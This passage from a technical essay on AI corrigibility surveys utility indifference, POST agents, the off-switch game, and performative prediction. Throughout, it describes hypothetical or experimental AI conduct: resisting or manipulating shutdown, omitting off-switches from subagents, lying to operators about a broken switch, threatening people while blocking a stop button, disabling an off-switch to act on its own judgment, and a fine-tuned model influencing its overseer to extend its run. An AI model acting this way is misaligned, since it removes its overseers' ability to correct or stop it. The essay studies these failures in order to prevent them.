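The designers can't just add 9 to the value of shutdown, because the value the agent expects from carrying on can change. If it wins a lottery and expects 100, it will want to avoid a shutdown worth 10. If it has a setback and expects only 5, it will want to cause the shutdown. The agent therefore has to calculate $f$ separately for each action, or for each possible history if it runs for longer.

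### Broken buttons and odd bets

The correction also removes any motive to keep the button working. Suppose a wire has come loose, so that a press would do nothing, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent makes the repair, normal operation is worth 9.9 and shutdown is worth 1, so $f$ is 8.9 and the agent expects 9.9. If it leaves the wire loose, it would keep running after a press, which $U_S$ might score at −100. But $f$ then rises to 110 and the agent expects 10, so it doesn't make the repair. The programmers could change the −100 to minus a million and get the same result, because the correction term offsets any penalty in $U_S$.

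Soares and colleagues prove this in general and apply it to the systems an agent builds. In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software to control the heavy machinery. If making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take any extra time, the agent leaves that feature out. So the method gives no guarantee about successors or subagents, which was one of their goals for it. They think this problem will be hard to fix because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent.

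The agent also makes strange bets. Before it knows whether its button will be pressed, it chooses the action with the highest expected $U_N$ given that the button is not pressed. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its expected $U_N$ given an unpressed button is then 10, so it builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely.

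An agent that can't reach its button could be more dangerous than one that presses it with an arm, because it could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button for it. If people tend to press the button after what the agent regards as good news, it has a reason to change them. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might solve this problem, but were less hopeful about the problem with successors.

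Arbital describes several attempted repairs. One gives normal operation a fixed weight of 0.75 and shutdown a fixed weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press, so that the agent gains nothing by changing that chance. But if an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, and those cases still get a weight of 0.75. Similarly, the agent can buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and treat winning as 75% likely.

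Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested that the agent should treat a press of the off-switch button as an outside intervention, unconnected to anything else that has happened. The agent then has no reason to tie the button to the asteroid. However, Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent would misjudge the real world, where people press buttons for reasons.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong got further with the narrower problem of whether a learning agent will learn to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, they found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, doesn't learn to avoid them. It values each situation by the best action available there, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. Another algorithm, SARSA, values situations by what actually happened next, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, though a simple change prevents this. Their results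 assume that the agent can't modify itself.

### Holtman's variants

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tests indifference on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Petrol cars earn the agent 2 each until people press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", and −2 each after that. Electric cars always earn 1. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't, people press the button after six steps. The agent obeys the button, but it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. With enough influence, it delays the press until after the run ends.

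If electric cars earn exactly 2 after the button press, the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Nobody could expect to set this number correctly in advance for a complicated agent, so Holtman adds a safety layer that makes the agent calculate the balancing value itself when the button is pressed. Holtman credits this idea to Armstrong.

Holtman proves that agents with this layer meet all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a composite utility function, including the one about successors. These agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. This is an advance on the 2015 result, but the proof covers only "non-hostile" worlds, and Holtman warns that other worlds may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. The second version of the paper also mentions a later example of an agent that meets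 all five conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the single button with a terminal through which people can keep revising the agent's goals. The design "partially, and sometimes fully" suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate these revisions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets the same behaviour from a design that is easier to follow. The agent works out which action would be best in an imaginary world that differs from the real one in some chosen respect, then takes that action in the real world.

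Suppose an agent can either make ten paperclips, for a reward of 10, or type a new goal into its terminal that will give a reward of $10^{10000}$ on the next step. An agent that plans with an accurate model will take over the terminal, and will fight its operators for it even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's agent plans with a model of an imaginary world, where the terminal's current goal also scores all later steps. Typing in a new goal would gain it nothing, so it makes paperclips.

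The same method gives the agent an emergency stop button that does nothing when pressed in the imaginary world. This removes the agent's direct incentive to guard the button, but Holtman points out that indirect incentives from its other goal remain. An agent that wants to make paperclips, for example, might consider threatening to kill people unless they help. The people in its imaginary world behave like real people, so the threat works better if the agent first blocks their way to the stop button.

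### Preferences only between lives of the same length

All of these methods give the agent a single scale of value and are meant to put shutdown and normal operation at the same point on it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents without such a scale. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from startup to shutdown. Such an agent may prefer a two-day life in which it makes twenty paperclips to one in which it makes ten, but it has no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life.

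In this proposal, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent in the usual sense. Someone who is exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint ice cream, and who prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, should also prefer mint with chips to pistachio. But a person who lacks a preference might pick at random between pistachio and either kind of mint, while always picking mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of one number to each flavour can represent these choices. A POST agent lacks a preference between lives of different lengths however much better one of them becomes, so nobody has to keep a correction term up to date.

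An agent that picks at random between long and short lives might resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that real actions usually change only the odds of a long or short life, and proves that, given some further conditions, a POST agent maximises expected utility as if the probabilities of the different lengths were fixed. Suppose an agent has an even chance of living for one day and making ten paperclips or living for two days and making twenty. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10% by giving up one paperclip in either case. An ordinary paperclip maximiser accepts, because its expected total rises from 15 to 18. The POST agent declines, because it would make nine paperclips instead of ten in a short life and nineteen instead of twenty in a long one.

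This rule works whatever the agent wants, and Thornley offers it as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. But it gives the agent no reason to avoid interfering with shutdown when doing so has no downside for the agent. The rule also resembles the fixed weights that Arbital criticises, so an agent that followed it literally might accept the same bet on a lottery ticket.

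Philosophers also object that a series of trades can leave an agent with gaps in its preferences paying for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might fill in the gaps. Thornley replies that such an agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but for this purpose it is enough that developers can train an agent to do it.

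### Experiments with POST

Researchers train such agents by reducing the reward for choosing the same length too often. The agent repeats a small task many times and can't tell which lengths it chose before. Suppose there are two lengths, the discount factor is 0.8, and the agent chose the long one in all of its first four attempts, two more than an even split. On the fifth attempt, the training multiplies the reward for a long run by $0.8^2=0.64$ and the reward for a short run by $1/0.64$, or about 1.56. Because the agent can't keep count, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

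Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, showed that very simple agents learn this. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and tested them on tasks that they hadn't seen in training. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays shutdown. The researchers scored them on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

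$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l),$$

which for two lengths is 1 if the agent chooses evenly and 0 if it always makes the same choice. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only the coins it could have reached in a run of the length it chose.

Agents with ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality. Agents with the new rewards scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. They also scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the agents with ordinary rewards, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

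Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it prompts in which it could extend its run by influencing a human overseer. A version trained with ordinary rewards chose to do so 91% of the time, and the version trained with the new rewards 47%. In June 2026 the team published a larger set of results in a post also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained two models with about eight billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs, then tested them on 500 questions of a new kind. In these, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower expected score for each run length. Doing so always raised its expected score overall.

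| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 → 0.998 | 0.709 → 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The last two rows matter more than the first because the models had no training on questions of that kind. A perfectly neutral model would never give up points to influence shutdown, but these models still assigned that choice an average probability of 23% to 30%. That is a large change for so little training, but the remaining probability would be far too high for an agent that could do real damage. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming less likely in a control test to influence shutdown even where doing so improved its score for every length. These are small models answering questions about imaginary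 points, so the results don't show how a highly capable agent would treat its own shutdown.

POST by itself also gives no guarantee about subagents, as Thornley concedes in a comment on the June post. The agent would create them if doing so looked good enough for every possible length of its life. Thornley expects this to be manageable, because exact copies of a neutral agent are neutral too, and because the agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was doing in order to delay its shutdown.

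### The safety tax

A safety tax is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Thorstad argues that POST has a high one, and compares the agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail or not, and in either case you are better off if you have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise does its best for each length of life, but ignores that it could do more good by living longer.

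The usefulness score does not reflect this loss. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or step on the button and collect one worth 4 in a longer run. An ordinary agent always gets 4. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 3, but still gets the maximum usefulness score. If the second coin is worth 1,000, the ordinary agent gets 1,000 and the neutral one averages 501. Thorstad is right that the loss can grow without limit as the coin gets more valuable. But with two possible run lengths, the loss is always less than half of what the ordinary agent collects. With more lengths, it can be a larger share.

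Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They say they chose it because an agent that always picked the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. They plan to test whether neutral agents are also useful in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that they can be, because they would act like an agent that is certain it can't change its own chances of shutdown, and such an agent can still do a lot of work. This seems plausible for a task like booking flights, where staying switched on isn't part of the job, but less so for a robot that has to keep its own battery charged, if running flat counts as shutdown.

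Whether POST justifies the burden it imposes depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the case for widespread resistance is weak, and so regards POST as a burdensome answer to a problem that may be much smaller than its designers believe.

### Comparison with a goal-free predictor

A predictor whose learned behaviour is free of goals has the same problem with the loose wire as the utility-indifferent agent. Neither would put any resources into repairing it, and neither would insist on an off-switch in the systems it helped to design. But an honest predictor will accurately tell an operator how likely it is that the wire is loose, provided the operator thinks to ask. The indifferent agent might give a false answer to the same question. If the truth would lead the operators to take it offline for an hour, and it would lose 0.1 of normal operation as a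 result, it does better by telling them that the wire is fine.

The predictor avoids the strange bets because they all come from the goal that the designers left in place. The agent builds the arm because its goal favors heads, and Holtman's agent considers blocking the stop button because its goal is to make paperclips. A system with no goal has no reason to do either, so it needs no correction term. Holtman notes that designers can always produce indifference by deleting every part of the agent's model that assigns utility. A predictor with no preferences would be this extreme case.

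However, a predictor has no safeguard if its designers are wrong about its goals, whereas POST is meant to work even if an agent has learned the wrong ones. The argument for predictors depends on training having produced no preferences about the world. If training has produced even a weak one, Thornley's theorem may apply.

Developers can also train and check for a lack of preference about one question more easily than about everything. Anyone can see how long a run lasted, so developers can reward the right behaviour accurately. Cullen and colleagues cite this as a reason POST may be easier to instil than good goals, although they haven't yet tested whether POST holds up better in unfamiliar situations. Nobody can observe as directly whether a predictor lacks preferences about the whole world.

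The predictor can also do less than a POST agent, which still collects coins, because it can only estimate where the coins are. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a drug works, since they only need an accurate answer. But someone who wants a machine to run a factory would have to connect the predictor to something that acts on its answers.

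## The off-switch game and deference from uncertainty

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown but doesn't give it a reason to accept shutdown. Stuart Russell and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to supply one. Suppose a robot is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. If the person reaches for the off-switch, the robot learns that it was probably about to do something the person wouldn't like, so stopping serves the robot's own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a simple model.

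### How the game works

The robot is considering an action that would be worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off-switch. This is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

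The robot's only aim is to get as much value as possible for the person. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of $U$ and 0. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

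Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person stops the action if it is harmful. The robot would therefore give up anything less than 4 to keep its off-switch working, which a utility-indifferent agent would not do.

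The switch has this value only because the person presses it for reasons connected with $U$. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the action's worth, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act. Thorstad's argument about shutdown requests relies on the same connection.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

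$$0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e.$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth $9.9-10e$, so it defers only if $e$ is below 0.01. In general, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

A robot that is completely certain defers only to a person who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think refusing to defer is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

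They also model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This person allows an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta=5$, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

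$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

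Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. They also found that excess uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot can be too sure to defer or defer too much to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a signal about their preferences, and if the person is not fully rational, the robot again needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone.

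### Fully updated deference

A robot that learns about people will tend to become more confident about what they want. In the example, a robot whose confidence rises from 60% to 99% tolerates far less human error. The Arbital page *updated deference* generalizes this into an objection. If a robot defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it can do even better by learning it from them. Once it has "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer.

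A robot that foresees this may not defer even at the start. Suppose it is 60% confident now that the action is good, but could study the person for a week and then judge the action correctly 99% of the time. The person errs 5% of the time. Deferring now is worth 5.5, while disabling the off-switch, studying the person and then deciding for itself is worth 5.9, so the robot disables the switch while it is still very uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. They warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

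It isn't obvious that this is bad if the robot really will be right 99% of the time, but the objection matters because the robot might be confidently wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know the colour, so it has some reason to listen to people. Once they tell it the colour is red, it has no further reason to listen to them and starts filling the universe with red paperclips.

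Leaving the AI with doubts it can never resolve doesn't help. An agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it knew its reward was the average of the possibilities. If designers instead make the AI believe that human behaviour carries no information about its goal, it can't learn from people, but it also has no reason to think they would decide better than it would.

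In Alexander's essay, Russell replies that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the AI should propose to people first unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also thinks the paperclip example works only because the AI starts out giving zero probability to everything people really want. If its final view of human preferences were only 0.1% off, he adds, people would probably still do much better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any rule anyone now knows how to write, the AI's remaining guesses would average out to something far from human values.

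Russell's first reply depends on people judging such proposals reliably. In the example, if the robot asks permission for its week of study and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, the plan is worth about 5.6 instead of 5.9, so the robot does better by not asking. The other replies depend on the AI's starting assumptions about human preferences, which Alexander thinks is the crux. His question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

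### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how easily this could happen. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the game, in which a robot infers a person's goals from what the person does. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and gives the robot instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

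The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it calculates that even the worse case is worth more than 1. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown command makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, since the faulty robot calculates that it would gain nothing by stopping.

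If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the command applies, it does so, and the average is negative again. Carey also tries a simple version of utility indifference that applies only once the robot reaches the switch. The faulty robot then avoids the switch for any trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts.

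Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that people can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. This seems right, since a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed. In the off-switch game, whether the robot lets itself be shut down depends on the same model of human preferences that may have gone wrong.

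A robot can also refuse to defer without any programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. But Alice might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

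Rob still loses nothing by hearing what Alice thinks. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel even if she said no. An agent that values information about people's preferences may therefore listen to what they say and still act against it.

Neth also challenges the assumption that AI agents always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it might be misled. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance that it will update wrongly. Any such chance, however small, makes refusing information the best choice in some situation.

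How much this matters depends on the numbers. In Neth's first example, taken from Russell, the value of the hotel ranges from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. Rob would then keep asking until Alice's error rate reached about 31%. Deference may therefore be common, but Neth argues that this isn't enough for "provably beneficial" AI, because a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. The more serious problem is that whether the robot defers depends on its prior over human preferences. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify those preferences correctly, but the prior is presumably just as hard to get right.

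### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, but still assume that the person is perfectly rational and that both players have the same goal.

In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0. If somebody does, the values are:

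| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person can't tell which type of code it has. The person's best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and defers only when the code is newer, the average rises to 7/4, the highest possible. So the assistant sometimes bypasses its off-switch, even though it shares the person's goal and the person makes no mistakes.

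Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always defers. If the person can see the whole number, the best arrangement has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3. Limited communication can also reduce deference. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always at least one best arrangement in which it defers every time.

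By the payoffs in the table, the person is better off when the assistant doesn't always ask. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, perhaps including keeping control. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. But an AI that is hard to shut down is likely to know much that its operators don't, and the original game leaves out this gap in knowledge, which is common in the cases that matter most.

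### Rewarding deference directly

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds deference into the agent's objective instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The agent gets separate scores for deferring, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to defer.

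For example, a robot that is 99% confident would lose 0.4 on the task by deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time. If the task has a weight of 1 and deference a weight of 50, the robot scores 50 for waiting and −50 for acting, so it waits. A sign error like Carey's in the task score wouldn't change this, but the same error in the deference score would make the robot stop deferring.

Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always defers, keeps the switch usable and tells the truth, however often the person errs and whatever each side knows. This doesn't guarantee that people benefit, since they may approve something harmful. The proof that they benefit on average assumes that the person always switches the agent off when stopping looks better than continuing, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average.

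A further theorem bounds the chance of a violation by agents that act over many steps and create other agents with the same five scores. The bound depends on how accurately the agent has learned the scores and how well it plans. But the theorem's conditions are much more restrictive than they look. Every safety margin must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a total that includes the four safety weights, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. The smallest margin is less than the smallest of those weights, and the total is more than four times that weight, so the conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. This means the agent must value a reward on the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An agent that short-sighted would have little reason to resist shutdown anyway, and would be bad at long projects.

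Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever violate these requirements, although checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. According to Nayebi, the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of estimating the five scores accurately. That could still be very hard for truthfulness and irreversible effects, especially if the agent understands the situation better than the people who provide the training data.

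### A system with no objective in the game

Bengio and colleagues hope to train a predictor whose learned behaviour involves no preferences between states of the world. If such a predictor were the player in the off-switch game, somebody would have to connect its output to the three options, because it has no moves of its own. All three options would have the same value for it, however confident it was about $U$ and however often the person erred, so it would have no reason either to disable the off-switch or to leave it alone.

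We therefore can't use the game to predict what such a system will do. Carey notes that if an agent is exactly indifferent, its choice "will often be undefined". Something other than a preference has to determine the choice, such as a habit from training or code that specifies what to do with the predictor's output. Carey considers a rule that always breaks ties in the person's favour, but points out that an indifferent agent would then defer whenever shutdown was possible, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own. This isn't a drawback for a predictor, because its designers don't want it to act on its own.

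A reason to defer is a stronger safeguard than the absence of a reason to resist. The robot with 60% confidence gains 4 from a working off-switch, so it will repair the switch if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 4, and it has a reason to stop others from tampering with the switch. The system with no objective won't repair or protect the switch. *AI Safety* (2026) describes LawZero's training method as removing incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or gain influence for the sake of a preferred outcome. The paper leaves operational controls to the wider system around the predictor.

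The robot's reason to defer can become a reason to resist. When its confidence rises to 99% and the person errs 5% of the time, the advantage of deferring falls from 4 to −0.4. This doesn't happen to a system with no objective, because it gains nothing from being right about what people want.

The robot tolerates a small training mistake better than the system that was supposed to have no objective. Suppose training accidentally leaves each with a slight preference for staying switched on. The robot with 60% confidence and a reliable person will still defer unless staying on is worth more than 10 to it, which is the action's value in the best case. The other system has no such margin, and Thornley's theorem covers even a tiny preference.

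Whether a robot is safer with a reason to defer or with no reason to resist therefore depends on what is more likely to go wrong. If people judge well and the robot understands them well, but training tends to leave unintended preferences, a reason to defer gives more protection. If developers can rule out such preferences, having no reason to resist is safer, because it doesn't depend on human reliability or the robot's prior.

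A predictor can make the same sign error about human preferences as Carey's robot. It might report a 95% chance that people would welcome a permanently orange sky (a side effect in one of Russell's examples), and anyone who believes this could make a terrible decision. But the error gives the predictor no reason to keep people away from its off-switch, because it doesn't act on its estimates of what people want. Carey's kind of failure can arise only if somebody builds an agent that does.

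A predictor without preferences also fits fairly well with Carey's small shutdown module. Carey wants the system to have no incentive to damage the module and a small incentive to keep it. The predictor meets only the first condition, so its operators would have to maintain the module themselves.

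## How scoring a predictor can reward influence and survival

Developers train a predictor by scoring its forecasts. Once people act on the forecasts, the score can depend on what those people do. If developers add up scores over time, the total can also depend on how long the predictor keeps running. Either effect could lead a system that only makes forecasts to favor some outcomes in the world over others.

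### Honesty when forecasts change nothing

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability $p$ that it will rain tomorrow. The quadratic loss, also called the Brier score, is $(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $p^2$ if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures the forecaster's error and is zero when $p=q$. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the weather is, which the forecaster can't change. So the best forecast is the honest one. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.3.

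A scoring rule is proper if no other report scores better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average. The logarithmic score, which is the penalty of $-\log p$ or $-\log(1-p)$ from the medical scan example, is also strictly proper, and developers use it to train language models. Unlike the quadratic loss, it has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

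Proper scores reward honesty, but they also favour forecasters whose questions are easier. A forecaster in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred loses about 0.01 points a day, while an equally skilled forecaster in a place with a 50% chance of rain each day loses 0.25. This is harmless as long as neither forecaster can change the weather.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is performative when announcing it changes the chance of the event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a bank's model of credit risk. Customers who know about the model may change their finances to get a better rating, and the model then stops working.

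Suppose a well-known forecaster announces the chance $p$ that a concert will sell out. Fans who hear a high number hurry to buy tickets, so the actual chance becomes $0.1+0.8p$. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it. The only fixed point here is 0.5, because $0.1+0.8\times0.5=0.5$. The table splits the expected quadratic loss into the same two terms as before.

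| Forecast | Actual chance | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The total is $0.25-0.6(p-0.5)^2$, so the only accurate forecast, $p=0.5$, has the worst score. Announcing that the concert is certain to sell out is inaccurate, but it makes the result so much easier to predict that the score still improves. Announcing that the concert can't sell out does equally well. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for making the result predictable, whether or not the concert succeeds.

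Under the logarithmic score, the highest-scoring forecasts are about 0.96 and 0.04. A forecast of 0.96 makes the actual chance about 0.87. The score therefore stops the forecaster from claiming certainty, but it still rewards a wrong forecast that influences the outcome.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a general version of this example, in which a forecast $\hat p$ moves the chance of an event from $q$ to $\alpha\hat p+(1-\alpha)q$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of influence. In the concert example, $q$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. Chan proved that, for any strictly proper score and any $\alpha$ above zero, an honest forecast is not optimal unless $q$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. When $q$ is 0.5, the result depends on $\alpha$. With the quadratic loss, an honest forecast is the best choice if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and the worst if it is above 0.5.

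Weak influence causes small distortions. If $q$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the best forecast under the quadratic loss is about 0.77, which makes the actual chance about 0.71. In this model, forecasters exaggerate in whichever direction the chance already leans. Chan also modelled the reverse case, in which a confident forecast makes the event less predictable and forecasters do best by being too cautious. For example, a candidate's supporters may not bother to vote if they think the candidate is certain to win.

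In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) allowed a forecast to affect the outcome in almost any way. They proved that if the influence varies smoothly and is in a certain sense random, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 both gets the best score and matches the chance it produces. They also proved that, for the quadratic loss with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the actual chance by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5.

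They then simulated questions with five possible outcomes, generating 1,000 random linear patterns of influence and calculating the forecast with the best quadratic score for each. In the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time, the best forecast was on average 0.100 away from the actual probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. The simulation used no trained model, so it shows what the score rewards but not how often such influence occurs in practice.

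Choosing a different proper score only partly solves the problem. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scores that make the error arbitrarily small if the influence has a known limit. But any such score must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. For questions with three outcomes, they proved that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

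### Maximising a score and settling on a forecast

A forecaster can also arrive at the fixed point without comparing scores. Suppose it starts by announcing 0.9 and finds that such concerts sell out 82% of the time. It then announces 0.82, finds that about 76% sell out, and keeps adjusting until it reaches 0.5. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the results it produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the best score once we count each forecast's influence on the results. In the concert example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

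Which of these a system learns depends on how developers train it. Ordinary gradient descent takes an outcome that has already happened and moves the forecast towards it, as if the forecast had played no part. With $f(p)=0.1+0.8p$, the average slope of the loss is

$$2\big(p-f(p)\big)=0.4(p-0.5),$$

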